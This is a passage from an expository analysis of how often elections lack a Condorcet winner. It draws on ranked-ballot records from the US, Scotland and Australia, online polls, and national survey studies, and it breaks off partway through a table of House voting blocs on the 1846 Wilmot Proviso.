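Researchers have gathered thousands of ballot records like those from Minneapolis and Oakland and computed every pairwise majority. They usually report the share of elections with no Condorcet winner, which can include exact ties for first place as well as top cycles. That share is around 1% or lower in public elections and above 20% in small online polls.

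### American elections

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 single-winner elections for public office, mostly from election office websites. Of these, 41 were from New York, 32 from San Francisco, 26 from Minneapolis and 21 from Oakland. They kept only races in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, so the count went to at least a second round. The Minneapolis Ward 2 race was the only one of the 182 (0.5%) without a Condorcet winner. Their Oakland data end in 2020, so they don't include the 2022 school board race.

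The filter raises the rate of top cycles because it excludes races that ended in the first round. Those races can't contain a top cycle, since a candidate with a majority of first choices beats every rival head-to-head. Graham-Squire and McCune think that at least 100 American ranked-choice elections had such a candidate. Adding 100 such elections would lower the rate to 0.35%.

Cycles among losing candidates are a little more common. McCune and McCune, who had already analysed 147 of the 182 races, found two such cycles in New York's 2021 Democratic primaries, one each in council districts 27 and 32. Both primaries had a Condorcet winner.

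Charles Munger Jr., the advocate of Ranked Pairs, counted about 300 American elections from before 2021, most of them municipal, and found a Condorcet winner in every one. If each election independently had a 1% chance of a cycle, the chance of seeing no cycles in 300 elections would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The count therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but it is compatible with any lower rate. The real limit is somewhat looser because elections in the same city share voters and parties, so they are not fully independent.

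Both known American cycles came after Munger's count and do not contradict it. At the rate reported in *BallotRank*, 2 cycles in 538 elections, a set of 300 elections would include no cycle about a third of the time.

Those 538 elections come from FairVote's public repository. They consist of 510 elections for public office between 2004 and 2024 and 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, by Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, uses the same repository together with PrefLib, an online library of ranking data. It does not exclude lopsided races such as Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won after his last rival had withdrawn. All but two of its 452 single-seat political races (99.6%) had a Condorcet winner. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority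 margins*, by Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), also found two exceptions, among 458 elections from an earlier version of FairVote's repository.

The four counts of one, two, two and two cycles cover largely the same elections, so there are almost certainly only two distinct American cycles, Minneapolis and Oakland.

### Scotland and Australia

Scottish councils fill most of their seats by the single transferable vote, a multi-winner form of instant-runoff voting that usually elects three or four members per ward. The ballots still show whether one candidate beats each of the others head-to-head. David McCune and Adam Graham-Squire assembled the ballot records, which cover almost every council election of 2012, 2017 and 2022. *BallotRank* uses 1,070 of these elections and finds 14 without a Condorcet winner.

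Minimax produces a tie in two of the 14 elections. Minimax ties when the two leading candidates have equal votes against each other and both beat everyone else, so these two elections may be exact ties rather than cycles.

The Australian ballots come from the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos. They cover mayoral elections in New South Wales in 2021, that state's legislative elections from 2015 to 2023, and Victoria's from 2018 to 2022. All 328 elections have a Condorcet winner.

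| Ballots | Elections | No Condorcet winner | Share | Rates compatible with the count (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.3% |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.2% |
| Australia | 328 | 0 | 0% | up to 0.9% |
| Total | 1,936 | 16 | 0.8% | |

The higher Scottish rate is probably not due to chance. If all three places had the same underlying rate, there would be less than a 1% chance of two or fewer of the 16 cases falling outside Scotland. One possible explanation is that Scottish wards have fewer voters and slightly more candidates than the American and Australian contests. Another is that parties often nominate several people in the same ward, and voters may have no settled order among candidates from one party.

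A top cycle in a Scottish ward does not always affect who takes office. In West Garioch, Aberdeenshire, in 2022, eight candidates competed for three seats. Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith formed a cycle among themselves, but each beat the other five candidates head-to-head, and all three won seats.

Other studies draw on the same Scottish and Australian records. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports that 13 of 1,171 elections had no Condorcet winner; only 132 of the 1,171 filled a single seat. Most of the 13 are Scottish cases already among the 14, so adding the two figures would count those wards twice.

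In the largest project, carried out in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD) analysed about 4,000 elections, about half of them political. The project's data site, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, lists 567 elections from America, 327 from Australia and 1,128 from Scotland, so it overlaps heavily with the collections in the table. IMD's main finding was that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods elected the same candidate in the great majority of cases.

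McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, used most of these political elections and found a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of them. They first ran an instant runoff until three candidates remained, because only 185 of the elections started with exactly three. Removing candidates this way can hide a cycle, because if the runoff eliminates one member of a three-candidate cycle early, one of the other two beats everyone who is left.

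### A probable cycle in Prahran

The Victorian ballots begin in 2018, so they miss a probable cycle in the seat of Prahran at the 2014 state election. The Greens candidate was third on first choices, behind the Liberal and Labor candidates, but transfers from minor candidates lifted the Greens above Labor. After Labor was eliminated, the Greens candidate beat the Liberal by fewer than 300 votes.

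If the count had eliminated the Greens instead, the Liberal would have beaten Labor by 25 votes. Officials never counted Labor against the Greens, so that result has to be inferred from how Liberal voters ranked the two. In other seats, including Richmond at the same election, Liberal voters tended to favour Labor. If they did so in Prahran, Labor very probably beat the Greens head-to-head, which completes a majority cycle.

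Ranked Pairs would then have elected the Labor candidate if Labor's majority over the Greens was larger than 25, because Labor's only defeat would have been the narrowest in the cycle. Thirteen voters switching from the Liberal to Labor would have made Labor the Condorcet winner. The inference depends on the habits of voters elsewhere, so Prahran does not belong in a count of confirmed cycles.

### Small polls and large elections

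The highest rates come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll. *BallotRank* finds no Condorcet winner in 26% of 22,309 polls. Ding and colleagues filter the same data release slightly differently and get 27% of 22,477. They also examine polls from the Stable Voting Dataset, which Holliday and Pacuit released in January 2026.

| Collection | Average voters | Average candidates | No Condorcet winner |
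|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting polls | 9 | 4.8 | 21% (205 of 974) |
| CIVS polls | 27 | 9.8 | 27% (6,050 of 22,477) |
| Scottish wards | 5,125 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Australian elections | 48,475 | 6 | 0% |
| American elections | 70,794 | 5 | 0.4% |

The CIVS figure seems to conflict with CIVS's help page *The Marquis de Condorcet*, which says that cycles involving the top candidate don't seem to happen often. Much of the difference comes from tiny polls. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, analysed 10,354 nonpolitical polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

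Exact ties also swell the 26% and 27%, since two evenly matched candidates tie about 15% of the time when 26 people vote.

As electorates grow, the rate of cycles falls more slowly in public elections than Tideman and Plassmann's spatial model predicts. For three candidates and 5,000 voters, their model implies a rate of about 0.1%, far below Scotland's 1.3%. Part of the gap arises because the Scottish elections have more candidates. With random ballots, going from three candidates to seven roughly quadruples the rate. The rest of the gap may come from circular opinions that don't disappear in larger electorates, but the multi-seat contests and the many incomplete ballots could also account for it.

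The effect of the number of candidates is harder to isolate. CIVS polls have twice as many options as Stable Voting polls and a higher rate of cycles, even though they have three times as many voters. The public elections show no clear pattern, since the Australian races have more candidates than the American ones but no cycles.

Some small electorates rarely fail to produce a Condorcet winner. Calia and colleagues also examined 77 sets of ballots from American baseball writers, who vote on awards such as most valuable player. Only two had no Condorcet winner. Thirty writers voted on one such award in 2016, about as many as in an average CIVS poll. Calia and colleagues suggest that the writers feel pressure to agree with an emerging consensus because their names are published with their votes. Three of 69 elections from trade unions and similar organisations had no Condorcet winner. Those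 ballots come from Tideman's collection, so they overlap with the data he used to fit the earlier of his two models.

Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, provide a cleaner test of how much agreement matters. Their 7,582 "elections" are rankings from sports, music charts and statistical indicators, in which a "voter" might be one stage of the Tour de France and the "candidates" the riders. From each type of ranking they drew 500 samples with exactly 15 candidates and 30 votes, so differences between the types can't come from size:

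| Type of ranking | Samples with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| Weekly boxing rankings | 100% |
| Daily Spotify charts within a month | 98% |
| Formula 1 races, by lap | 84% |
| Tour de France, by stage | 75% |
| Cities, by quality-of-life indicator | 37% |
| All types | 86% |

Boxing rankings barely change from week to week, so the "voters" nearly all agree. The city rankings have only 12 underlying "voters", and some of them conflict because big cities tend to have both good access to healthcare and a lot of pollution. Across all types, another 8% of the samples had a candidate who lost to nobody but tied with somebody. In the remaining 6%, every candidate lost to at least one other, so the majorities formed a cycle.

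These figures show that 30 voters and 15 candidates can produce almost no cycles or a great many, depending on whether the rankings share a common order. They can't be used to estimate how often political elections produce cycles, because the rankings didn't come from an electorate choosing a winner.

### Close races and exact ties

A cycle can have large margins, as in Condorcet's 60-voter example, but the best-documented real cycles each have at least one very small margin. The smallest was 19 votes in Minneapolis, 48 in Oakland, 9 in West Garioch and probably 25 in Prahran.

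A close race between two candidates is not enough to create a cycle, however. A cycle needs at least three candidates, each of whom beats one of the others and loses to another. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, 13,318 people voted on five candidates. James Bray beat the strongest rival with only 51% of the ballots that ranked either of them, and beat the other three with between 59% and 72%. A small shift in opinion would have made the rival beat Bray, but it would have created a cycle only if one of the other three had also beaten the rival.

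The choice of voting rule also matters more in close elections. Calia and colleagues measured closeness by the gap between the two highest Borda scores. Instant-runoff voting and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, disagreed in 25 of 430 elections, and most of those 25 were among the closest.

The closest result was a tie in Portland, Maine, in 2021, where each finalist received 8,529 votes. If a candidate's true support is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a tie among 17,058 votes is about 1 in 3,400. Graham-Squire and McCune put the winner's final share at 44.5% of all ballots cast, so roughly 2,100 voters ranked neither finalist. Any one of them could have broken the tie by ranking one of the two.

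Graham-Squire and McCune nevertheless report a Condorcet winner in this race, presumably because their program read a few unclear ballots differently from the city's software.

### Why an older tally found 9.4%

Before these collections existed, the usual evidence was a tally of 37 published studies, which found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%. That is more than ten times the rate in the 1,936 public elections and slightly above the 8.77% for random ballots.

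One reason is selective reporting. Researchers can publish an article about a cycle, but an election with an ordinary Condorcet winner rarely merits one. Suppose researchers looked at 2,500 elections, of which 1% had cycles. If they published all 25 cycles but only 240 of the other 2,475 results, the literature would show 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9%. Nobody knows how many results without cycles went unpublished, but selective reporting could easily inflate the rate roughly tenfold.

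The tally also mixes large electorates with small ones. Researchers have found occasional cycles in parliaments and committees but very few in mass elections, and the CIVS polls show that small groups lack a Condorcet winner much more often. The overall average therefore depends mainly on how many small groups the tally includes.

The newer collections avoid most of the reporting bias because they include whole sets of ballot records regardless of the result. They are still not a random sample of elections, because they cover only places that use ranked ballots and release the full data.

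### Do the completion rules disagree?

*BallotRank* applies Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze to all 16 public elections without a Condorcet winner. The three rules choose the same candidate in 14 of them, and the other two are the ones with ties. We would expect this if most of the cycles involve only three candidates.

How the rules measure a majority has mattered more. Ding and colleagues found that Minimax by margins and Minimax by winning votes produced different winners in Minneapolis and in Govan, a Glasgow ward that voted in 2007. West Garioch appears to be a third case. Grant's only defeat was by 9 votes, Smith's by 14 and Payne's by 70, so Grant wins by margins. But *BallotRank* lists Payne as the winner under all three rules, which makes sense only if the rules used winning votes, as they evidently did for Minneapolis.

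| Election | Minimax by margins | Minimax by winning votes |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Arab | Worlobah |
| Govan, Glasgow, 2007 | Dornan | Flanagan |
| West Garioch, Aberdeenshire, 2022 | Grant | Payne |
| Oakland District 4, 2022 | Hutchinson | Hutchinson |

So the winner depends on the measure in at least three of the 16 elections. The measure changes the winner less often in online polls. Among those without a Condorcet winner, the two versions of Minimax disagree in 3% of the Stable Voting polls and 9% of the CIVS polls, or about 2% of all CIVS polls. This may be because voters in public elections leave many more candidates unranked than members of a small club usually do, but three or four elections are too few to establish a rate.

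Even so, the choice between instant-runoff voting and a Condorcet method affects more elections than the choice of completion rule. Graham-Squire and McCune found two races in which instant-runoff voting did not elect the Condorcet winner (Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022) and one race with no Condorcet winner. In Calia and colleagues' data, instant-runoff voting did not elect the Condorcet winner in 1.6% of political races, and 0.4% had no Condorcet winner.

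### Blank rankings and instant-runoff ballots

All these counts describe what voters wrote on their ballots, and most voters did not rank everyone. In 430 American single-seat elections, Calia and colleagues found that 42% of voters ranked only one candidate and 26% filled in the whole ballot. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) examines almost 5.5 million Scottish ballots, of which 14% rank only one candidate and 13% are complete.

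In 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 races, the ballot had too few rankings for voters to order all the candidates. The winner of the final round had less than half of all the ballots cast in 57 of those 72 races, but in only 38 of the other 110. In a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, an extreme case, the winner finished with 24%. A pairwise majority in such a race may represent only a small part of the electorate.

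Some cycles probably go undetected because voters leave rankings blank. If everyone ranked only one candidate, every pairwise comparison would follow the order of first choices, which can't be circular. The more single-candidate ballots an election has, the more its majorities resemble that order. But blanks can also create a cycle where voters' full preferences have none. The net effect is unknown, so the 0.8% rate could be too low or too high as an estimate of how often voters' full preferences produce a cycle.

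The other limit, which Kok and colleagues raised, is that almost all the public elections used instant-runoff voting or its multi-winner version. Under those rules, a voter's second choice counts only after the first has been elected or eliminated, so ranking more candidates cannot hurt the favourite. Voters might rank fewer candidates under a Condorcet method, which uses all the rankings at once and so lacks that protection.

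CIVS polls do use Condorcet methods, so they offer a partial check. In polls with at least 300 votes, Myers's rate of 1.2% is close to Scotland's, which suggests that Condorcet rules do not by themselves make cycles common. But those polls were nonpolitical, and people choosing a book for a reading group have much less reason to vote strategically than supporters of a candidate for mayor.

### The ballots of November 2026

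None of the collections above includes ballots from the ranked-choice elections of 3 November 2026, held in two American states, two counties and twelve cities, where more than four million people could rank candidates. Hutchinson (2026) published preliminary results for FairVote the next day in *Ranked choice voting delivers better city elections*, but they follow the rounds of the instant runoff and omit some of the pairwise comparisons.

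Round totals are sometimes enough to show that a top cycle is very unlikely. In the race for chair of Multnomah County, Oregon, Shannon Singleton had 101,878 first choices, Julia Brim-Edwards 69,424 and Sharon Meieran 44,860. After Meieran's elimination, Singleton led Brim-Edwards by 115,854 to 90,130. A cycle would therefore require Meieran to beat Singleton head-to-head. About 57,000 of Brim-Edwards's supporters (82%) would have to rank Meieran above Singleton, even if none of the rest ranked Singleton above Meieran.

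The county's District 2 race is harder to judge. Serena Cruz led until the count eliminated Nathan Ong Norris, whose supporters then put Bri Williams ahead. The round-by-round results show that Williams beats Cruz, but only the full ballot records would show how Ong Norris would have done against either of them.

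## Surveys from 253 national elections

Counted ballots can reveal cycles only where voters rank candidates, and in most national elections they make a single choice. Researchers can instead use surveys that ask people what they think of every party, including those they didn't vote for. The broadest such study, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (*Public Choice*, 2025), covers 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Only one of the 253, Peru's presidential election of 2011, has a top cycle, and that cycle disappears when the respondents are weighted to match the electorate better.

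### From ratings to rankings

The data come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES), an international project that adds the same questions to national post-election surveys. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10 by how much they like them. Barbaro and Kurella turn these ratings into rankings, so someone who gives A 7 points, B 9 and C 4 ranks them B, A, C. They then treat each survey as a small election and count the majority preference between every pair. The study includes 424,413 people who rated at least one party or candidate, or about 1,700 per election.

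A respondent who gives two parties the same rating counts for neither side of that comparison. Parties that a respondent didn't rate rank below all those they did. This rule hurts little-known parties, so Barbaro and Kurella also tried giving each unrated party the median rating it received from everyone else. Some Condorcet winners changed, but cycles remained about as rare.

Two further tests check how fragile the results are. The first draws 10,000 new samples for each election from the original respondents. Each sample is as large as the original, but some people appear more than once and others not at all. This technique, the *bootstrap*, estimates how much the result might have changed if the survey had reached different people.

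The second test adds a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, again 10,000 times per election. This breaks nearly all ties between equal ratings and reverses a one-point difference about 15% of the time, but it almost never reverses a two-point difference. The test therefore shows whether the result depends on differences too small for a 0-to-10 scale to capture reliably.

### Peru and other unclear cases

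None of the 212 parliamentary elections has a cycle that leaves it without a Condorcet winner. In 198 of them and in 34 of the 41 presidential elections, none of the 10,000 resamples has such a cycle.

The cycle in Peru's presidential election appears in the original sample and in about 26% of the resamples. For some surveys, the CSES supplies weights that correct for voter groups with too few respondents. With these weights, none of the Peruvian resamples has a cycle, and former president Alejandro Toledo is the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them.

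Peru also held a parliamentary election in 2011, and it is the least certain of the parliamentary cases. Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material to ’On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox’* (2025) lists the share of cycles in each test. These are the elections with at least 5% in either one:

| Election | Resamples with a cycle | Random-noise trials with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
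| Peru 2011 (parliament) | 18% | 11% |
| Iceland 2003 | 11% | 2% |
| Hong Kong 2012 | 8% | 3% |
| Latvia 2018 | 8% | 0% |
| Chile 2017 | 7% | 5% |
| Romania 2009 | 6% | 2% |
| Italy 2006 | 5% | 6% |
| Croatia 2007 | 1% | 5% |

In Iceland, many respondents gave several parties equal ratings, so relatively few people decided each comparison. Most of the cycles disappear when random noise breaks those ties. Weighting the respondents can make cycles more or less likely. It removes the cycles from Peru's parliamentary election, but in Croatia it raises the share of resamples with a cycle from 1.2% to 11.4%.

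The article says that no presidential election except Peru's has cycles in as many as 4% of resamples, but the supplement gives 6% for Romania's 2009 presidential election. The supplement also lists two joint winners each for Slovenia in 1996 and Hong Kong in 2012, which suggests exact ties. These details don't change the main result, because most resamples have no cycle even in these elections.

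Cycles among lower-placed parties are also rare. Barbaro and Kurella checked every possible group of three parties or candidates, 8,099 in all, and found five cycles (0.06%). Random ballots would produce about 700. Four of the elections have a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the parties or candidates below it.

If we accept the weighted result for Peru, none of the 253 elections had a top cycle. That rules out rates above about 1.2% at 95% confidence, if the elections are independent. The rate in national elections could still be as high as in the ballot collections, where 0.8% of public elections had no Condorcet winner. At that rate, 253 elections would include no cycle about 13% of the time. The 41 presidential elections are the closest match to a Condorcet method, because it elects one person. On their own, they only rule out rates above about 7%.

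### A close race in the Netherlands

The closest three-way contest in the study is the Dutch parliamentary election of 2017. The survey has 938 respondents, and the three leading parties in the pairwise comparisons are D66, a centrist liberal party; the VVD, a conservative liberal party; and GroenLinks, the Greens:

| Majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| D66 over VVD | 342 to 327 | 15 |
| VVD over GroenLinks | 376 to 368 | 8 |
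| D66 over GroenLinks | 309 to 274 | 35 |

D66 is the Condorcet winner. With margins this small, a slightly different sample could easily reverse one of the majorities, but that would usually just change the order of the parties. If GroenLinks beat the VVD, the order would become D66, GroenLinks, VVD. If the VVD beat D66, it would become VVD, D66, GroenLinks. A cycle would appear only if GroenLinks beat D66 and the other two majorities stayed the same, or if those two majorities both reversed and D66 still beat GroenLinks.

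Barbaro and Kurella illustrate the difficulty by imagining 16 extra respondents who all rank GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66. With them, the VVD would beat D66 by one vote, GroenLinks would beat the VVD by eight, and D66 would still beat GroenLinks by 19, forming a cycle. But only 50 of the 938 respondents have this ranking, so the chance that 16 new respondents would all share it is practically zero.

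A cycle is easier to produce than it looks in this illustration, because a resample redraws all 938 respondents instead of adding 16. The supplement's counts of respondents with each ranking allow a rough calculation. GroenLinks should overtake the VVD in about 38% of resamples, and the VVD should overtake D66 in about 27%. Both should happen in only about 3%, rather than the roughly 10% expected if the events were independent, because drawing more people who dislike the VVD helps GroenLinks to overtake it but also helps D66 to stay ahead of it. In about a third of the resamples where both happen, GroenLinks would also overtake D66, which would prevent a cycle.

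Including the other route to a cycle, the total is about 2%. Barbaro and Kurella report 0.01%, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts. Still, a cycle is unlikely by either figure.

Germany's 2013 election shows the more common pattern, in which only one majority is close. The Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by 799 to 772, and the Social Democrats come out ahead in about a quarter of the resamples. But the Christian Democrats' lead over the Greens is so large that it never reverses, and none of the resamples has a cycle. Australia in 2019 and Argentina in 2015 are similar. In each, a different party wins in 16% to 20% of the resamples, but the party in third place never moves up.

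### Wrong winners are more common than cycles

Earlier research reached the same conclusion about samples. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, used eight surveys, each covering three parties or candidates: five from West German elections between 1961 and 1976, one from France in 1988, and two from the United States in 1992 and 1996. For each of many sample sizes, they drew 10,000 random samples and compared the majorities in each sample with those in the full survey.

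The 1976 German survey was the hardest to reproduce. In the full survey, the Social Democrats beat the Christian Democrats, and both beat the Free Democrats, though only 8% of respondents ranked the parties in that order.

| Sample size | Cycle | Correct winner | Correct order of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 46% | 11% |
| 500 | About 0% | 66% | 65% |
| 2,000 | About 0% | 81% | 81% |

Even among samples of 2,000 people, nearly one in five has the wrong winner, but practically none has a cycle. We would expect these figures if the Social Democrats led the Christian Democrats by about two percentage points. Chance often reverses a lead of that size, but the Free Democrats are too far behind for the reversal to create a cycle.

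In the American survey of 1996, where Bill Clinton had large leads over Bob Dole and Ross Perot, a sample of 20 people gives the correct winner 86% of the time and a cycle less than 1% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues found that samples were more likely to produce a wrong order than a cycle in all eight surveys, except where both probabilities were practically zero. Sampling error is therefore a much bigger problem than the Condorcet paradox for anyone using a sample to judge what a majority wants.

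Evidence about individual politicians also comes from the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German poll in which people score leading politicians from −5 to 5. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song 2021) used 1,022 of these surveys from 1977 to 2019, with an average of 930 participants and 10.6 politicians. Of the 181,579 possible groups of three politicians, 206 formed a cycle (0.11%), including some that involved ties. *The Frequency of Cycles and Condorcet Inconsistency with IRV* (Song 2021) treated 811 surveys as elections. Five had no Condorcet winner (0.6%), and one had a cycle among the three leading politicians.

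These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same politicians appear in multiple surveys and most were never rivals for a single office. But they show that cycles are about as rare when people rate individuals as when they rate parties.

### The party in the middle

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to people mostly preferring parties close to their own ideology. Their explanation only requires that few people rank the middle party last. No large survey fits the stricter condition of single-peaked preferences exactly, because with 1,700 respondents, nearly every possible ranking of three parties occurs.

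A cycle needs voters with all three rankings in a circular set (ABC, BCA and CAB, or their opposites). Each candidate comes last in one of the three, so if B is in the middle and few voters rank B last, one of the rankings is scarce in either set.

The Dutch survey fits this description. Of the 643 respondents with a clear least favourite among the three parties, 19% put D66 last, 39% GroenLinks and 42% the VVD. In Minneapolis and Oakland, by contrast, every candidate in the cycle was last on at least 28% of the ballots that ranked two or more of the three. The margins were small in all three contests, but only the Dutch one had an obvious compromise candidate.

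To test the explanation more widely, Barbaro and Kurella compared 1.76 million ratings from 249 elections with the distance between each respondent and each party on a left-right scale. Distance alone accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. A one-unit increase in distance lowers a rating by 2.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 across elections. These estimates suggest that ideology matters far more in some elections than in others, although Barbaro and Kurella say that the effect does not vary significantly between elections.

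They also found that three separate dimensions were enough to explain the ratings in 49% of elections and two in another 34%, so a single left-right line rarely explains them fully. The lack of cycles is still consistent with the spatial models, which predict very few in large electorates if opinion is spread fairly evenly around a centre. But the surveys don't directly show that opinion is spread this way.

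### Possible cycles in Denmark and the United States

According to Barbaro and Kurella, earlier research had found likely cycles in only two national elections, Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. The Danish case comes from the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who studied eight Danish elections. Barbaro and Kurella could not check the 1994 result because the CSES data for Denmark begin in 1998. For the 1998 and 2001 elections, they found the same Condorcet winners as he did, using different surveys. This suggests that the two methods are comparable and that the 1994 result should be taken seriously.

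The American case is weaker. In *Condorcet Loser in 2016*, Potthoff and Munger (2021) used ratings of the four leading presidential candidates from the American National Election Studies. They conclude that there may have been no clear Condorcet winner, but that the Libertarian Gary Johnson may have been one. They are more confident that Donald Trump would have lost head-to-head to Hillary Clinton, to Johnson and to Jill Stein of the Green Party. If so, any top cycle must have consisted of those three. Barbaro and Kurella could not examine this election either, because the CSES collected ratings of only two candidates.

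Another possible American cycle comes from the race for the 2016 Republican nomination. In spring 2015, a Monmouth University poll asked respondents to choose between four potential candidates, two at a time. Song notes that Kurrild-Klitgaard found a cycle among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker. Because respondents compared the candidates directly, this result doesn't depend on turning ratings into rankings. But the poll took place long before the primaries, when many people may not have had settled opinions.

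These cases show that cycles in national opinion are possible, but we can't use them to estimate how common cycles are, because of the same selective reporting that probably inflated the older 9.4% tally. A survey collection like the CSES largely avoids this problem. Barbaro and Kurella report that Lachat and Laslier's 2024 study comparing voting rules across countries also found almost no cycles in party elections.

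### Why another study found few Condorcet winners

*The Core of the Party System* (Desai and Kalandrakis, 2022) appears to contradict these findings. Desai and Kalandrakis examined 196 election surveys from 56 countries and concluded that 113 had no Condorcet winner. They also used CSES ratings, and the disagreement comes mainly from how they treat equal ratings rather than from the data.

Suppose 45 of 100 people prefer party A to party B, 40 prefer B to A, and 15 rate them equally. Barbaro and Kurella would count A as beating B by five votes, as a Condorcet method would. Desai and Kalandrakis require at least half of all respondents to prefer A, so the 15 equal ratings count against A and it does not beat B. To be a Condorcet winner, a party has to pass this test against every rival.

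D66 falls well short of the stricter definition. It beat the VVD by 342 to 327, but 342 is only 36% of the 938 respondents, and 57% of respondents did not distinguish between at least two of the three leading parties. Clinton easily meets the definition in 1996, when 58% of respondents preferred him to Dole and 68% preferred him to Perot. The stricter definition therefore favours parties and candidates in contests where most people have an opinion about every pair.

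Desai and Kalandrakis also use a different statistical test, which assumes that a given party meets the standard against every rival and rejects this only if the survey results would then be unlikely (at the 5% level). This gives parties the benefit of the doubt in close cases, and 83 surveys have a party that could be a Condorcet winner. The published version, in Kalandrakis and Desai's *The Core of the Party System* (2025), puts more emphasis on avoiding errors from running many tests at once. It finds a Condorcet winner in 13.8% of surveys, and in 42.3% at most.

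The other surveys do not necessarily contain cycles. Desai and Kalandrakis also looked for *core parties*, those to which more than half of all respondents preferred no rival. Every survey had at least one party that could meet this definition, and on average nearly three out of six did. If a top cycle consisted of absolute majorities, no party would be in the core. They usually found several parties among which no absolute majority preferred one to another, which is a lack of strong opinions rather than a cycle.

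Which definition is better depends on the question. Desai and Kalandrakis wanted to identify parties with enough support to lead a government, so it made sense to ask whether most people preferred them. Barbaro and Kurella's definition is the relevant one for estimating how often Ranked Pairs would need to resolve a cycle, because it counts majorities as Ranked Pairs does.

But equal ratings remain a weakness of both studies. Desai and Kalandrakis point out that some people may rate their favourite carefully and then give the same low score to all the parties they dislike. On a ranked ballot, those people might have put the disliked parties in order.

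### Condorcet winners who lost

Barbaro and Kurella's surveys suggest that elections fail to choose the Condorcet winner much more often than they lack one. The Condorcet winner became president in 78% of the presidential elections. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won the presidency despite losing every pairwise comparison in the survey, while the Condorcet winner, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas Solórzano, came third.

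In parliamentary elections under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party 61% of the time. D66, the Condorcet winner in the Netherlands in 2017, finished fourth with 12% of the vote. But proportional representation isn't meant to give all the power to one party, and the Condorcet winner joined the government after about nine in ten of these elections.

The Borda count, a simple alternative to a Condorcet method, would close most of this gap. Applied to the same ratings, it chooses the Condorcet winner 93.4% of the time. It would still disagree with Condorcet methods in about one election in 15, much more often than a completion rule would matter.

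### What a sample can't detect

A survey of 1,700 people can't reliably determine a head-to-head result as close as the one in Minneapolis, where Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes out of 8,093. The equivalent margin in the survey would be four votes, while chance alone typically changes a margin by about 40. A survey of such an electorate would usually show an ordinary ranking, even if the full count contained a cycle. The 253 surveys are therefore good evidence against cycles with large majorities, but much weaker evidence about the narrow cycles that have appeared in real ballots.

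The ratings also come from interviews after the election, when some people may exaggerate how much they like a successful party or hide their support for an unpopular one. Barbaro and Kurella cite German data in which people's ratings closely matched the rankings they gave directly. But voters under a Condorcet method might rank candidates strategically, which survey respondents have no reason to do.

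Most of the surveys concern national parties, not the candidates who compete in a district. *Plurality Rule, Majority Principle and Indeterminacy in German Elections* (Barbaro and Steiner, 2023) simulated how voters in the 2017 German election would rank their local candidates. The simulation identified Condorcet winners, but it had to infer the rankings from a national survey. A local candidate's personal reputation can disrupt the usual left-right pattern, and a national survey rarely has enough respondents in one district to detect this.

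## The Wilmot Proviso of 1846: a disputed cycle in Congress

Mass elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner, so their results seldom depend on a completion rule. The strongest argument that cycles matter anyway comes from the political scientist William Riker, who argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that skilled politicians can create and exploit them. Several of his examples come from American politics before the Civil War, including a House of Representatives vote on slavery in land taken from Mexico.

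### Money for a treaty

The United States went to war with Mexico in May 1846. President James K. Polk expected to gain a large amount of territory and wanted money for negotiating the treaty (*The Wilmot Proviso 1*, on the history blog elektratig, 2008). On 8 August, near the end of the session, he asked Congress for $2 million.

A group of northern Democrats led by David Wilmot of Pennsylvania proposed an amendment to the bill. The amendment, known as the Wilmot Proviso, made it a condition of acquiring any Mexican territory that "neither slavery nor involuntary servitude shall ever exist" there. According to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Wilmot Proviso*, the House passed the bill with the amendment, and the votes split almost entirely along sectional lines. The Senate never voted on it. An attempt there to save the amendment by delaying the vote until the end of the day backfired, and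 the bill died.

The House therefore had three options: the appropriation alone (P, for the plain bill), the appropriation with the ban on slavery (B), and no bill (N). Riker divided 172 members into eight groups and worked out how each would have ranked the options. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker reproduce his list:

| Group | Members | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Administration Democrats | 7 | P, B, N |
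| Northern Free Soil Democrats | 51 | B, P, N |
| Border Democrats | 8 | P, B, N or P, N, B |
| Southern Democrats | 46 | P, N, B |
| Northern prowar Whigs | 2 | N, P, B |
| Northern antiwar Whigs | 39 | N, B, P |
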